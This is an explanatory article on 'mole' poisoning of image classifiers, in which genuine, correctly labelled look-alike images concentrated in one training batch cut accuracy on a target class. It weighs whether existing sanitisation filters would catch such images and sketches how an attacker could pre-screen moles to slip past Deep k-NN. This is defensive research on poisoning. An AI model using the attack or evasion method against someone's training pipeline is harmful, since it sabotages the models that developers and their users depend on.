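# Defending image classifiers against poisoning with correctly labelled look-alike images

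## What are mole samples, and how do they poison an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck or frog. It learns from a training set, a large collection of labelled pictures, so anyone who can influence the collection can influence the classifier. Data poisoning means choosing or altering training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. Most of the poisons researchers have studied involve wrong labels or altered pixels, but *Mole Recruitment* (Wisdom, Gokhale and colleagues, 2023) describes one that involves neither. The researchers took a finished classifier and trained it slightly further on genuine, correctly labelled photographs of the trucks it was most likely to mistake for cars, along with ordinary photographs of the other classes. Its accuracy on cars fell by 50 percentage points.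 They called the confusing photographs moles and left defences to future work.

### Scores, probabilities and gradient steps

A neural network passes an image through many layers of arithmetic, each with adjustable numbers called weights. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, the image's features, and the last layer combines these into one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores, which can be positive or negative, into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Course slides from UC Berkeley give an example with three classes whose scores are 1, −2 and 3, which softmax turns into 0.118, 0.006 and 0.876. If the three classes are truck, frog and car, the classifier's answer is "car", with a probability of about 88%.

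Suppose the picture shows a truck and is correctly labelled "truck". Training usually measures how wrong the answer was with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here the loss is 2.13. If the truck class had received a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increased, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this gradient step many times, each time on a small batch of images.

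*Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training* (Keren, Sabato and Schuller, 2016) shows that, with cross-entropy loss, an image's effect on the gradient is proportional to the network's errors on that image. The error for each class is the probability the network gave minus the probability it should have given, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the truck above, the errors are −0.882 for truck, +0.006 for frog and +0.876 for car. The training step moves each score in the opposite direction to its error, so it raises the truck score, lowers the car score by almost the same amount and barely changes the frog score. An unmistakable truck to which the network already gives a probability of 0.99 has an error of only −0.01 on its own class, so the confusing truck has about 88 times as much effect on the gradient for the truck score.

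### Poisons that alter labels, pixels or nothing

The crudest way to poison an image classifier is label flipping. The attacker labels some images of trucks as "car", and the network learns the false association. A person who looks at the images can spot the wrong labels, so much research has gone into clean-label poisoning, where every training image has a correct label.

The best-known clean-label attacks change pixels instead. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started from a test image *t* that the attacker wants misclassified and an ordinary image *b* from another class. They then searched for an image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

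‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

f(x) stands for the features of *x*. The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the ordinary image, so that an honest labeller still gives it the ordinary label, and β balances the two. When the network trains on the poison, it shifts its decision boundary (the dividing line between two classes) to include the poison in its labelled class, and the target, which is close by in feature space, may end up in that class too. On a dog-versus-fish classifier where only the last layer was retrained, a single poison image was enough in all 1,099 trials. When every layer could change, the attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

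In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, to some training images, and the network learns to connect the patch with a class the attacker has chosen. It then assigns that class to any image with the patch and classifies other images normally.

Mole attacks fall outside the categories in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which divides poisoning into attacks that modify labels, attacks that modify inputs, and attacks that modify both or fabricate whole samples. A mole attack is clean-label in the literal sense that every label is correct, but the survey uses "clean label" as another name for perturbing the input, and moles are not perturbed.

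Researchers also use the word "targeted" in different senses. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates availability attacks, which degrade a model across the board, from targeted ones, which change its output on a small number of chosen samples. In most of the research, that number is one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, define the goal as changing the prediction for one specific test image and leaving all others unchanged. Success varies widely even with this narrow goal. In 900 attacks on aeroplane pictures, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than two times in five. Wisdom and colleagues also call their attack targeted, but they mean that it targets a whole class. Zhao and colleagues have a better name for this, a single-class attack. A defender can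 detect that a class has lost half its accuracy by measuring each class separately, but a single misclassified picture does not visibly change any accuracy figure.

### What makes an image a mole

The definition starts from two classes. The attacked class, *a*, is the one whose accuracy the attacker wants to lower. The confounding class, *c*, is the one that supplies the images. Any classifier shown an image *x* labelled *c* gives some probability to class *a*, written P(y=a|x), and this is the image's off-class probability. The strongest mole is the image of class *c* with the highest off-class probability:

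m* = argmax P(y=a|x), taken over all images *x* of class *c*

An attacker who wants N moles picks the N images with the highest off-class probabilities. The truck in the worked example, with an off-class probability of 0.876 for car, would be a strong candidate.

Under this definition, an image is a mole only relative to a scorer, the model whose probabilities are used to rank the images. The scorer need not be the model under attack. Wisdom and colleagues point out that moles also need not look confusing to a human, and they show examples of cats misclassified as dogs and satellite pictures of rivers misclassified as highways.

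The poison batch consists of the N moles plus N randomly chosen images from each other class, including the attacked class. With ten classes and N = 100, that makes 1,000 images, of which 100 are moles and 900 are ordinary. The experimenters kept the class counts equal because a batch made up mostly of trucks would bias any classifier towards answering "truck", and they wanted to rule that out as the cause of any damage they saw. This design, called class-balanced poisoning, also gives an attacker a batch whose class counts look normal.

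### Why the boundary moves

The error formula goes most of the way to explaining the damage. In the last layer, the score for class *j* is (leaving out a constant) the inner product of a list of weights *wⱼ* with the image's features *h(x)*: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. A gradient step on a mole *x* with errors *eⱼ* changes *wⱼ* by −η·eⱼ·h(x), where η is the step size. The score that some other image *x′* gets for class *j* therefore changes by

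−η · eⱼ · (h(x) · h(x′))

Let *x′* be a real car. The mole is a truck that the classifier mistook for a car, so its features resemble a car's and the last factor is large. The real car's score for "car" falls in proportion to 0.876, and its score for "truck" rises in proportion to 0.882. A frog's scores hardly change, because its features are quite different. One mole does little harm, but a hundred shift the scores in the same direction, and the cars that were closest to the boundary cross it first.

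The hundred ordinary cars in the batch counteract the moles only weakly, because the classifier already gets most of them right and their errors are close to zero. If a typical car had an error of 0.02 and every mole had the same error as the truck above, the cars would have a combined weight of 2, while the same number of moles would have a combined weight of 88.

This sketch covers only one step in one layer. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, a pixel-altered poison rotated the last layer's boundary by 23 degrees on average when only that layer could learn. When the whole network could learn, that boundary barely moved, because the network changed its earlier layers until the poison's features sat among those of its own class again. Where inside a network moles take effect is an open question, and Wisdom and colleagues list feature-level explanations as future work. Their evidence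 for the mechanism comes from the classifier's output. In one run they attacked four pairs of CIFAR-10 classes at once, including dogs with cats as the confounding class, and afterwards the classifier labelled over 600 more dog pictures as cats. These mistakes run from the attacked class to the confounding class, as the sketch predicts.

### The offline experiment

The first experiment was a proof of concept with a single model and no stream of new data. It used three standard ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land). The classifiers were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are convolutional networks of 18 and 50 layers, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which uses a mechanism called attention.

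The same test was run on each ordered pair of classes, 90 in every collection. The classifier was trained normally, and its own probabilities were used to pick the 100 strongest moles. It was then trained further on the poison batch, and the change in its accuracy on the attacked class was recorded. A hundred moles come to about 0.2% of the training data, and for the ResNets, training on the whole poison batch took two gradient steps. The table gives the average changes over 50 trials, in percentage points.

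| Model | Attacked class | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | worst pair | −55.1 ± 6.0 | −38.6 ± 3.6 | −21.1 ± 10.7 |
| ResNet-18 | mean of all pairs | −2.7 ± 0.3 | −2.6 ± 0.1 | −0.1 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | worst pair | −55.2 ± 4.5 | −15.3 ± 1.5 | −48.6 ± 22.9 |
| ResNet-50 | mean of all pairs | −5.9 ± 0.3 | −0.9 ± 0.1 | +4.0 ± 0.4 |
| ViT | worst pair | −42.8 ± 5.7 | −54.9 ± 13.8 | −31.7 ± 6.0 |
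| ViT | mean of all pairs | −12.8 ± 1.2 | −16.8 ± 7.7 | −5.1 ± 0.7 |

The gap between each model's two rows matters more than either row alone. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost 55.1 points on its worst pair and 2.7 on the average pair. (Elsewhere the paper puts the worst pair, dogs attacked with cats, at 51.6, a difference within the spread between trials.) The loss at the 95th percentile was 13.6 points, so only four or five of the 90 pairs did worse. Most pairs lost little, and with ResNet-50 on EuroSAT, the average attacked class even gained 4 points.

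Mole samples work mostly between classes a person would guess, such as dogs and cats, cars and trucks, or coats and shirts. They have no effect between frogs and horses. Planes and birds are a more surprising pair that also works, which the experimenters attribute to the sky in the background. The effect can be stronger in one direction. Truck moles lowered accuracy on cars by 50.4 points, while car moles lowered accuracy on trucks by only 21.2 points. Attacking cats raised the accuracy on cats, perhaps because the classifier was already poor at recognising them, with an accuracy of about 60%.

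The ViT averages overstate the harm done by the moles, because the ViT lost some accuracy on all classes during the extra training, whichever pair was under attack. The moles' effect is easier to see in the ResNet results, where accuracy hardly changed on the other classes and usually improved a little on the confounding class. This is what one would expect if the moles were shifting a single boundary.

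The offline setting is artificial as a threat because the attacker has to query the victim model to find the moles, and then get it to train on a hand-picked batch after its normal training has ended. Wisdom and colleagues point out that shuffling the training data avoids the attack.

### Moles in continual learning

Some models can't be trained on all their data shuffled together, because the data arrive over time. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data batches, often without keeping all the old data. A persistent problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at old classes as it learns new ones. Many methods counter this with replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier classes into later training. Others store no examples and instead limit how much the model can change.

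This is also the setting in which poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. NIST lists three real cases, Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept updating on what users sent them. In the VirusTotal case, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. Researchers have since built poisons specifically for continual learners. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) made a trained learner forget its earlier tasks by adding noise to the data for a new one. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less data, only that of the current task, and targeted learners that store no old examples.

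The mole version adds no noise. Wisdom and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-Subset, each with 100 classes of photographs, and split each into ten tasks of ten classes. They used classes in the current task as confounding classes against classes from earlier tasks, and attacked several pairs at once. They scored images with CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions that can give probabilities for any list of text labels, so the attacker needed no access to the victim model. After each task from the second onwards, the learner made one pass over the poison batches. At the end, they compared its accuracy with that of a learner trained without them.

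The results are relative losses (a fall from 40% to 30% is a 25% loss), so they can't be compared directly with the offline figures. Each result is the median over the attacked classes, averaged across five trials.

Among the three methods without replay, LwM lost the most, 48.6% (± 13.2) on CIFAR-100 and 22.7% (± 15.3) on ImageNet-Subset. Among the methods with replay, DER lost the most, 12.8% (± 3.0) and 21.0% (± 1.0). Some of the other spreads are larger than the loss itself. On CIFAR-100, LwF, which has no replay, lost 17.9% (± 21.6), and IL2M, which has replay, lost 6.6% (± 17.4). In one setting on ImageNet-Subset, IL2M did very slightly better on the attacked classes than before.

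The DER result on ImageNet-Subset is stronger than the more often quoted 48.6% for LwM. DER started from 72.0% accuracy, and its 42 to 50 attacked classes lost between 20% and 21% in every version of the attack, with very little variation between trials. LwM had only 21.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 before the attack, and its median covers just 11 classes. The DER result is good evidence that moles chosen by an outside model can hurt a capable one. It also complicates the idea that replay protects against the attack. Replay was associated with much smaller losses on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-Subset the worst case was nearly the same with or without it.

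With SSRE, the third method without replay, the attacked classes lost only about 7% on CIFAR-100, while classes overall lost 18% to 19%. The first number is a median and the second a mean, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that the extra pass of training did harm of its own. The experiment had no comparison run with an extra pass over random images to test this.

### Concentration and timing

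Every mole in the offline experiment was already in the clean training set. The classifier had trained on those images many times without harm, so the images themselves can't be the poison. The hundred strongest moles make up 2% of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of trucks. Normal training mixes them in random order with the other trucks and 5,000 images of cars. In the poison batch, they are the only trucks, and no further training follows to correct the boundary between trucks and cars.

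Work on ordinary training, with no attacker or chosen pair of classes, also suggests that difficult images help in a broad mix but do harm when little else is left. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored each training image by the overall size of the network's errors on it early in training, the same errors that give a mole its strong influence on the network. When they trained only on the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose slightly, because the network relied on high-error images to place its boundaries. But when they kept only the most extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. They suspect that those images no longer covered the variety of the real data.

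Some separate evidence suggests that timing matters. *Mole Recruitment* changes both the mix of images and when they arrive, so it can't separate the two effects. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) comes closer. In its experiments on 60,000 training images of digits, the attacker changes only the order of the examples, not the images or labels. By the fourth pass through the data, all four orderings gave lower accuracy than normal training. The effect was modest, and the models kept learning. Accuracy also fell generally rather than in one particular class, so the result makes it plausible that order matters in mole attacks but doesn't show how much.

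An attacker using moles therefore needs some influence over which genuine images reach the model together and when, but no control over pixels or labels.

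## Would filters that look for unusual images notice a mole?

A common defence against poisoning is data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious examples before training. A filter scores each training image by how unusual it is and discards those that score above a threshold. Researchers have tested such filters on images with altered pixels or wrong labels, but nobody appears to have published a test on moles. The best way to predict what a filter would do with a mole is therefore to look at how it scores images.

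### Distance from the class centre

The simplest rules measure how far an image lies from the rest of its class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two of them. Both start from the class centre μ, which is the average of all the images (or of their features) with the same label. The sphere filter keeps an image *x* if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

and the slab filter keeps it if

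|(x − μ) · (μ − ν)| ≤ s

where ν is the centre of the other class, and the thresholds *r* and *s* determine how much data the filter discards. The sphere filter treats every direction alike. The slab filter measures only how far an image has moved along the line between the two centres.

A mole should stand out along that line, because a truck that a network mistakes for a car has features that lie towards the cars. Suppose each image has 100 features, and that among trucks each feature varies independently, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A typical truck then lies about 10 units from the truck centre. A mole that sits 4 units towards the cars, but is ordinary in every other way, lies about 10.7 units out. About one in seven ordinary trucks lie at least that far out, so the sphere filter would have to discard all of them to catch the mole. Along the line between the centres,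 the same mole is 4 standard deviations out, farther than all but one truck in ten thousand.

The slab filter looks promising but has drawbacks. It ignores direction along the line, so it also discards the trucks that look least like cars. A defender could fix that by dropping the absolute value. Steinhardt and colleagues also worked with only two classes. In a ten-class dataset, nine lines connect each class to the others, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker will use.

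Both filters depend on which data is used to compute the centres. Steinhardt and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and combined the sphere and slab filters. With centres computed from clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data. When the defender computed the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could move the centres and rotate the line between them, and the error reached 40%. The dataset was still safe with 5% poison or less.

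The mole batch is an extreme case of this problem. The 100 moles are its only trucks, so a defender who computes the truck centre from that batch gets the centre of the moles, and none of them looks unusual. The defender has to compute the centre from other data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes a defender who builds the filter from clean starting data that the attacker can't touch. A continual learner that keeps no old images could do something similar by saving the centres, since each is only a list of numbers. The saved centres would go out of date as the network's features changed, however.

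Filtering by distance alone gives mixed results on real image features. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) removed the CIFAR-10 images farthest from their class centres. This caught only 395 of 800 poisons made by the *Poison Frogs!* method. It caught 509 of 510 made by another method, which surrounds the target image with poisons, but also discarded 9.1% of the clean images.

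### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the fixed line between centres with one computed from the data. Their procedure trains a network on everything, collects the features of all the images with one label and subtracts the average. It then finds the direction *v* in which those features vary most, and gives each image *x* the score

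((h(x) − average) · v)²

where h(x) stands for its features. If the defender thinks a class may hold up to 100 poisons, the filter removes the 150 highest-scoring images from that class, does the same for every other class, and retrains. On CIFAR-10 that would cost 1,500 images.

The method works well on the poisons it was built for, which are pictures from another class with a small trigger added and the wrong label. When Tran and colleagues put 250 of these into a CIFAR-10 class, the network usually misclassified most test images that carried the trigger. Filtering removed all or nearly all of the poisons in most runs, and the error on triggered images fell to about that of a clean network.

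Those poisons stand apart because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network amplifies it. The theory behind the method states how far apart the two groups have to be. The filter is sure to separate them if

(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. A hundred moles among 5,000 trucks give ε = 0.02, so the averages would have to be at least 17 standard deviations apart. But moles are simply the trucks at one edge of the class. If trucks followed a bell curve along the line towards the cars, the outermost 2% would average only about 2.5 standard deviations from the others. Real features may have longer tails, and the filter can succeed without meeting the condition, but the guarantee is a long way from covering moles.

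The direction *v* might also be the wrong one. Trucks may vary most by colour or camera angle, in which case the filter would discard trucks with unusual colours or angles and keep the moles. Tran and colleagues tested a class with a lot of natural variety by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and hiding triggered cars among them, and the filter removed every car. But cars resemble neither cats nor dogs, so finding them is much easier than finding the most dog-like cats.

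The filter also has trouble with subtler poisons. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) placed 100 poisons with no visible trigger among 800 images and told the defender which class held them. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the filter flagged was a poison, because the poisoned and ordinary images weren't far enough apart.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start from the features in the last hidden layer. For each class, they compress each image's features to ten numbers, then split the images into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On handwritten digits with triggers and wrong labels, the split matched the true division between poisoned and clean images 99.97% of the time.

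K-means always produces two groups, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues offer three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst about 70 to 30, so a very small group is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how cleanly the two groups separate. Scores above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggest poison.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender retrains without one group and asks the new network to classify it. If more of its images go to some other class than to their own label, the group counts as poison.

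A hundred moles would probably not form their own cluster, because they have no shared trigger. K-means would more likely split 5,000 trucks by some large natural difference, such as front and side views. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined a related problem, backdoors that exist in networks nobody has poisoned. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without these backdoors overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that even deliberate triggers can be too faint to detect, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10.

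If the moles did end up in one group, exclusionary reclassification might well flag it, because a network that had never trained on those trucks would probably classify many of them as cars. But the moles would then appear to be mislabelled cars. As a quick repair, Chen and colleagues suggest relabelling such a group with its apparent source class and continuing to train, which here would teach the network that genuine trucks are cars.

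The paper's text describes grouping images by label, but its pseudocode groups them by the network's prediction. The label and prediction match when a backdoor succeeds. But if the network still classifies a mole as a car, the pseudocode would group it with the cars, where its truck label would expose it without any clustering.

### The labels of an image's neighbours

Deep k-NN, the filter that Peri and colleagues proposed, directly uses that kind of disagreement. For each training image, it finds the *k* images with the most similar features and takes the most common label among them. If the image's own label is different, the filter removes the image.

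This rule seems the most likely to catch a mole. If a truck's features place it among the cars, most of its neighbours will have the label "car", and the filter will remove it, even though the truck is genuine and the moles have nothing artificial in common. A weaker mole may still have more trucks than cars around it, in which case it passes. Filtering by the classifier's own predicted probabilities would probably give similar results.

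Peri and colleagues found that *k* should be one to two times the number of images in a class. If *k* is too small, a tight cluster of poisons can outvote the clean images around it. With *k* set to 5,000 on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN removed 799 of the 800 *Poison Frogs!* poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images. Against the poisons that surround their target, it removed all 510 and 4.3% of the clean images. In both attacks the poisons sit among images of the target's class, and Peri and colleagues warn that the filter may work less well against poisons that don't.

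The vote also needs enough neighbours of the right kind. In a pool of 5,000 trucks and 5,000 cars, 100 moles can't outvote the cars around them. But the poison batch has only 100 cars to its 100 moles, so other moles could come close to a majority among a mole's neighbours. Continual learning makes this worse, because the attacked classes come from earlier tasks, and a learner may have kept few of those images or none. Peri and colleagues found a version of this problem, in which the filter missed more attacks when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating images in the smaller class to match the others brought the filter's success rate back to nearly 100%. A learner with a small replay memory could do the same, as long as the few images it kept were reasonably typical.

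### Isolation in gradient space

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, which runs during training and compares images by how they would change the network, rather than by their features, which describe how the network represents them. After 10 to 30 passes through the data, EPIC computes a gradient for every image and, within each class, picks representative images called medoids, equal to 10–30% of the data. It then assigns every image to the medoid with the most similar gradient and drops from training any medoid with no other image assigned to it. EPIC repeats this process every few passes.

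The idea came from an experiment on gradient matching, an attack that alters pixels so that training on the poisons pushes the network in the same direction as training on a mislabelled target. When a network trained from scratch on 500 such poisons, only about 8% of them were responsible for the attack's success. Those few had gradients unlike any others in their class, which makes them detectable.

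Moles are different. EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the features that enter the last layer, which is each class's error multiplied by that class's weights, added up. For the truck with a 0.876 probability of being a car, this comes to

0.876 w(car) + 0.006 w(frog) − 0.882 w(truck)

or roughly 0.88 times the difference between the car weights and the truck weights. Any other truck that the network confuses mainly with cars has a gradient in almost the same direction, only longer or shorter. Moles chosen for one pair of classes should therefore lie along a line, close to one another. Yang and colleagues say that poisons which cluster in this way are what an attacker would need to get past EPIC. They thought such poisons would be expensive to make, but an attacker who uses moles gets them simply by choosing images.

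EPIC might still drop some moles. Most trucks have gradients close to zero, so a few medoids can represent thousands of them, and many of the remaining medoids may fall among the high-error images and represent only themselves. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger. In any case, EPIC as designed would start too late for the offline attack, which comes after normal training has finished. Within the poison batch, it could compare moles only with other moles.

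Yang and colleagues also ran most of these filters against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 25% of the time in a shortened training run. Deep k-NN lowered the success rate only to 21% and lengthened training from 15 minutes to nearly two and a half hours. Spectral signatures lowered it to 17%. Activation clustering lowered it to 9%, but test accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.2%. The mildest version of EPIC lowered it to 2.7%, with a test accuracy of 90.9%, and took 22 minutes.

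### SAGE and a wider comparison

The filters described so far all work without confirmed examples of poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a few. An expert inspects a small sample of the training data and marks each image as clean or poisoned, and the filter compares the rest of the training data with those images. On CIFAR-10, the standard set of marked images has 22, with two clean images from each class and two poisons.

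SAGE uses a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to turn each image into features. It then measures the cosine similarity between an image *i* and each verified image *j*, which is 1 when their features point in the same direction. The estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned is a weighted average:

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The filter removes the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. Since there are ten clean images for every poison, an image has to be noticeably more similar to the poisons than to the clean images to be removed. With τ at 13, the value learned in one of Han and colleagues' tests, a difference in similarity of about 0.18 would be enough.

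Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Deep k-NN, EPIC and Meta-Sift. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a small clean subset, but here they used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. The table gives averages over 20 trials. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 on CIFAR-10, and by up to 8 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Feature collision is the *Poison Frogs!* method, and bullseye polytope surrounds the target with poisons.

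| Dataset and attack | Measure | No filter | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, feature collision | attack success | 25% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| | poisons found (of 500) | – | 497 | 85 | 42 | 454 |
| | images removed | – | 769 | 273 | 1,000 | 9,190 |
| CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope | attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
| | poisons found (of 500) | – | 496 | 176 | 84 | 481 |
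| | images removed | – | 832 | 363 | 1,000 | 9,237 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | attack success | 95% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| | poisons found (of 500) | – | 480 | 39 | 51 | 60 |
| | images removed | – | 897 | 225 | 1,000 | 20,174 |
| Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope | attack success | 30% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| | poisons found (of 250) | – | 126 | 78 | 3 | 87 |
| | images removed | – | 187 | 220 | 1,000 | 40,036 |

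SAGE found by far the most poisons per image removed. SAGE and EPIC look equally good against gradient matching if we ignore how many images they removed, but EPIC discarded 40% of the dataset. It found only 60 poisons there, while discarding 40% of the images at random would have found about 200. This fits Yang and colleagues' account that most gradient-matching poisons are harmless and bunch together, and that EPIC removes the few harmful ones.

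The attack success rates are imprecise because, with only 20 trials, each success or failure changes the rate by 5 percentage points. The accuracy figures are also odd. In the gradient-matching test, Deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 images, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing less than half a percent of the data shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the runs with and without a filter probably differed in some other way. Part of the protection credited to the filters may come from that difference.

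Deep k-NN was much worse at finding poisons here than in Peri and colleagues' own tests. Their feature-collision poisons began as blends of an ordinary image with the target, which may have placed them more firmly among the target's class. The filter's success seems to depend heavily on how far the poisons move in feature space, which nobody has measured for moles.

Han and colleagues also tested three backdoor attacks in which the attacker uses a fixed trigger but selects which correctly labelled images will carry it. A mole attacker also works by selecting images. Activation clustering barely affected the three attacks, and each trigger still worked at least 89% of the time. SAGE reduced the rates to between 27% and 46%.

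A more basic problem with using SAGE against moles is that it needs verified poisons. An expert can confirm that someone has altered an image's pixels, though even this is hard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of correctly labelled poisons with altered features. A mole has no alteration to find. The expert sees a real truck labelled "truck" and marks it as clean, and SAGE then uses it as evidence that similar images are clean too. An expert can't tell whether a single photograph is poison by inspecting it, because the harm depends on which images arrive together.

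After an attack, a defender could mark the moles that did the damage as poison anyway, and SAGE would then search for images that resemble them. But SAGE compares images using features from a network trained on different data, not from the scorer used to pick the moles. Two moles for the same pair of classes may not be similar in those features, and an image of an ordinary truck may be similar to both. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could beat SAGE by making the poisons more varied.

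### Attacks built to pass the filters

The attackers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) planned for the filter, unlike most of those in the tests above. The paper studied five filters: the sphere, the slab, and three that remove, respectively, points with a high training loss, points outside the main directions of variation, and points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The last filter ignores labels, unlike Deep k-NN. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

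The attackers used two ideas to get the poison past the filters. One was to put the poisoned points close together. A point with several others beside it doesn't look isolated, and a model is more likely to fit a group than a single stray point, so the group's loss stays low. Koh and colleagues proved that copies of just two points, one from each class, can achieve any result that many scattered points can, provided the defender uses a two-class linear support vector machine or logistic regression and the filter's boundaries are fixed and convex.

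Crowding doesn't work against the sphere and slab filters, because 3% poison hardly moves a class centre, so the attacker instead looks for harmful points that the filter accepts. One version of this attack repeatedly moves each poisoned point in the direction that most increases the test error. If the point leaves the region that the filter accepts, the attacker moves it back to the nearest acceptable position. A faster version first chooses a bad set of model weights, then solves for acceptable points that would lead training to those weights. On the Enron data, it reached 17% error in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for the first version.

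| Dataset | Task | Error before | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | spam or ordinary email | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | positive or negative review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | dog or fish, from network features | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | little change |

Both large increases in error were on text, where the classifiers were linear and took thousands of word counts as inputs, which gave the attacker many ways to evade the filters. Error rose less on the two image datasets, and Dogfish's 8% overstates what a real attacker could do, since the poisons were lists of feature values that might not correspond to any possible photograph. The proof about two points also doesn't extend to deep networks. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how an image network would fare, and even weaker evidence about moles, because a mole attacker has to choose from existing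 photographs rather than place points at will.

The two ideas apply to moles better than the numbers do. First, a mole batch is already concentrated. Second, Steinhardt and colleagues attributed the differences between datasets partly to how far apart the classes are. The 1s and 7s are far apart, while the two kinds of film review are close together. Moles work only between classes that are close together, where a distance filter is least able to tell a poison from an ordinary image.

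An attacker who knows the filter wouldn't need Koh and colleagues' optimisation either. Against Deep k-NN, they could run the same neighbour vote, discard every mole that fails and use the strongest of the rest. This would weaken the attack. If the remaining moles had off-class probabilities of about 0.45 instead of 0.876, each would push on the boundary about half as hard, and the attacker would need roughly twice as many.

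## Can moles be found by a classifier's confidence in another class?

An attacker finds moles by looking for trucks with a high off-class probability for cars. A defender can do the same with a filter that runs every incoming truck through a classifier and sets aside those it classifies as cars. Wisdom and colleagues call a filter the most obvious response to their attack, though they did not build one. The closest tested methods are those for finding wrong labels, because a "truck" that a classifier takes for a car may really be a mislabelled car.

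### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe the best-known of these methods in *Confident Learning*. The method requires the labels and out-of-sample probabilities, which are predictions for each image from a model that did not train on it. To get these probabilities, they split the data into four parts, trained a network on three, scored the fourth, and repeated this until every image had a score.

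The method then gives each class a threshold, which is the average probability that images labelled *j* receive for their own class:

tⱼ = average of P(y=j|x) over all images *x* labelled *j*

An image labelled *i* counts as a likely member of class *j* if P(y=j|x) ≥ tⱼ. If it meets several thresholds, it is assigned to whichever of those classes has the highest probability. If it meets none, it is left out. The totals go into a table called the confident joint, with a row for each label and a column for each likely true class, so suspected errors lie off the diagonal.

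Because some images drop out of the count, the method scales each row up to the full number of images with that label. Suppose that of 5,000 images labelled as trucks, 4,000 count as trucks, 40 count as cars and the rest pass no threshold. The method then estimates that 40 / 4,040 × 5,000, or about 50, are mislabelled cars.

Northcutt and colleagues tested five rules for choosing what to remove:

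- every image whose most probable class differs from its label;
- every image that the confident joint counts off the diagonal (the default);
- the images in each class with the lowest probability for their own label, up to the estimated number of errors in that class;
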